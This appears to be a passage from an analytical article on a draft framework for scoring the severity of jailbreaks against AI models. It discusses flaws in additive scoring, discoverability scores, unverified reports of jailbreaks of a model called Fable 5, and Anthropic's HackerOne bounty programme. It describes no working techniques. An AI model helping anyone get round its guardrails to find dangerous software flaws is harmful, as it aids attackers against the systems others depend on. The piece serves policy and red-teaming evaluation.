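A moving baseline can also hide a growing risk shared across models. Suppose three companies release models that can all find the same dangerous flaws after a simple jailbreak. Jailbreaking any one of them adds little, because an attacker could use either of the others, so all three jailbreaks might score zero. These scores fairly reflect the harm that one company could prevent alone, but they are a poor measure of what a government could achieve by asking all three to improve their guardrails.

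Adding the scores can also rank a minor jailbreak above a serious one. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a well-known trick that is easy to use on many tasks but barely helps an attacker could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that gives experts a major new ability on a few targets could score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Under the draft, reviewers can raise the second score but can't lower the first. Multiplying the scores might reflect risk better, but a severe jailbreak that scored 0 for being secret would then have a total of 0.

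A method gets a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even though somebody else might soon find it. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it could make a dangerous weakness look less serious because the first person to find it was discreet.

The draft also doesn't specify when a government should withdraw a model. Anthropic commits to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. That leaves open how long a developer should have to fix a less severe jailbreak before officials intervene.

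### The catalogue jailbreaks and the HackerOne programme

Hall of 0DIN reported eleven catalogue jailbreaks for Fable 5 and expected the number to rise once access returned. The eleven remain unverified, and his post describes neither the method nor the judge. It also doesn't show whether any of them was universal or gave access to Mythos-level abilities, so his claim is compatible with Anthropic's statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak.

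Anthropic and Axios attribute the government's order to Amazon's report, while Hall wrote that Pliny's viral jailbreak had led to it. Sacks's description of a trusted partner fits Amazon much better than Pliny, an independent researcher who posts jailbreaks in public.

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks when it restored Fable 5. Researchers can submit techniques for review, and Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. El lado del mal says the severity framework is used to measure reports to the programme. Techniques that only reveal Claude's hidden instructions are out of scope. Anthropic's launch announcements don't include reward amounts or results.

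Grading by capability gain could produce more useful reports than testing only whether the model complied. Researchers would have a reason to try a technique on difficult flaws and to check whether weaker models could find them too. This work takes more time and expertise, and testers outside the major companies may not have suitable code. Anthropic could help by supplying a private set of test programs with flaws of known difficulty, so that every submission is measured against the same baseline.
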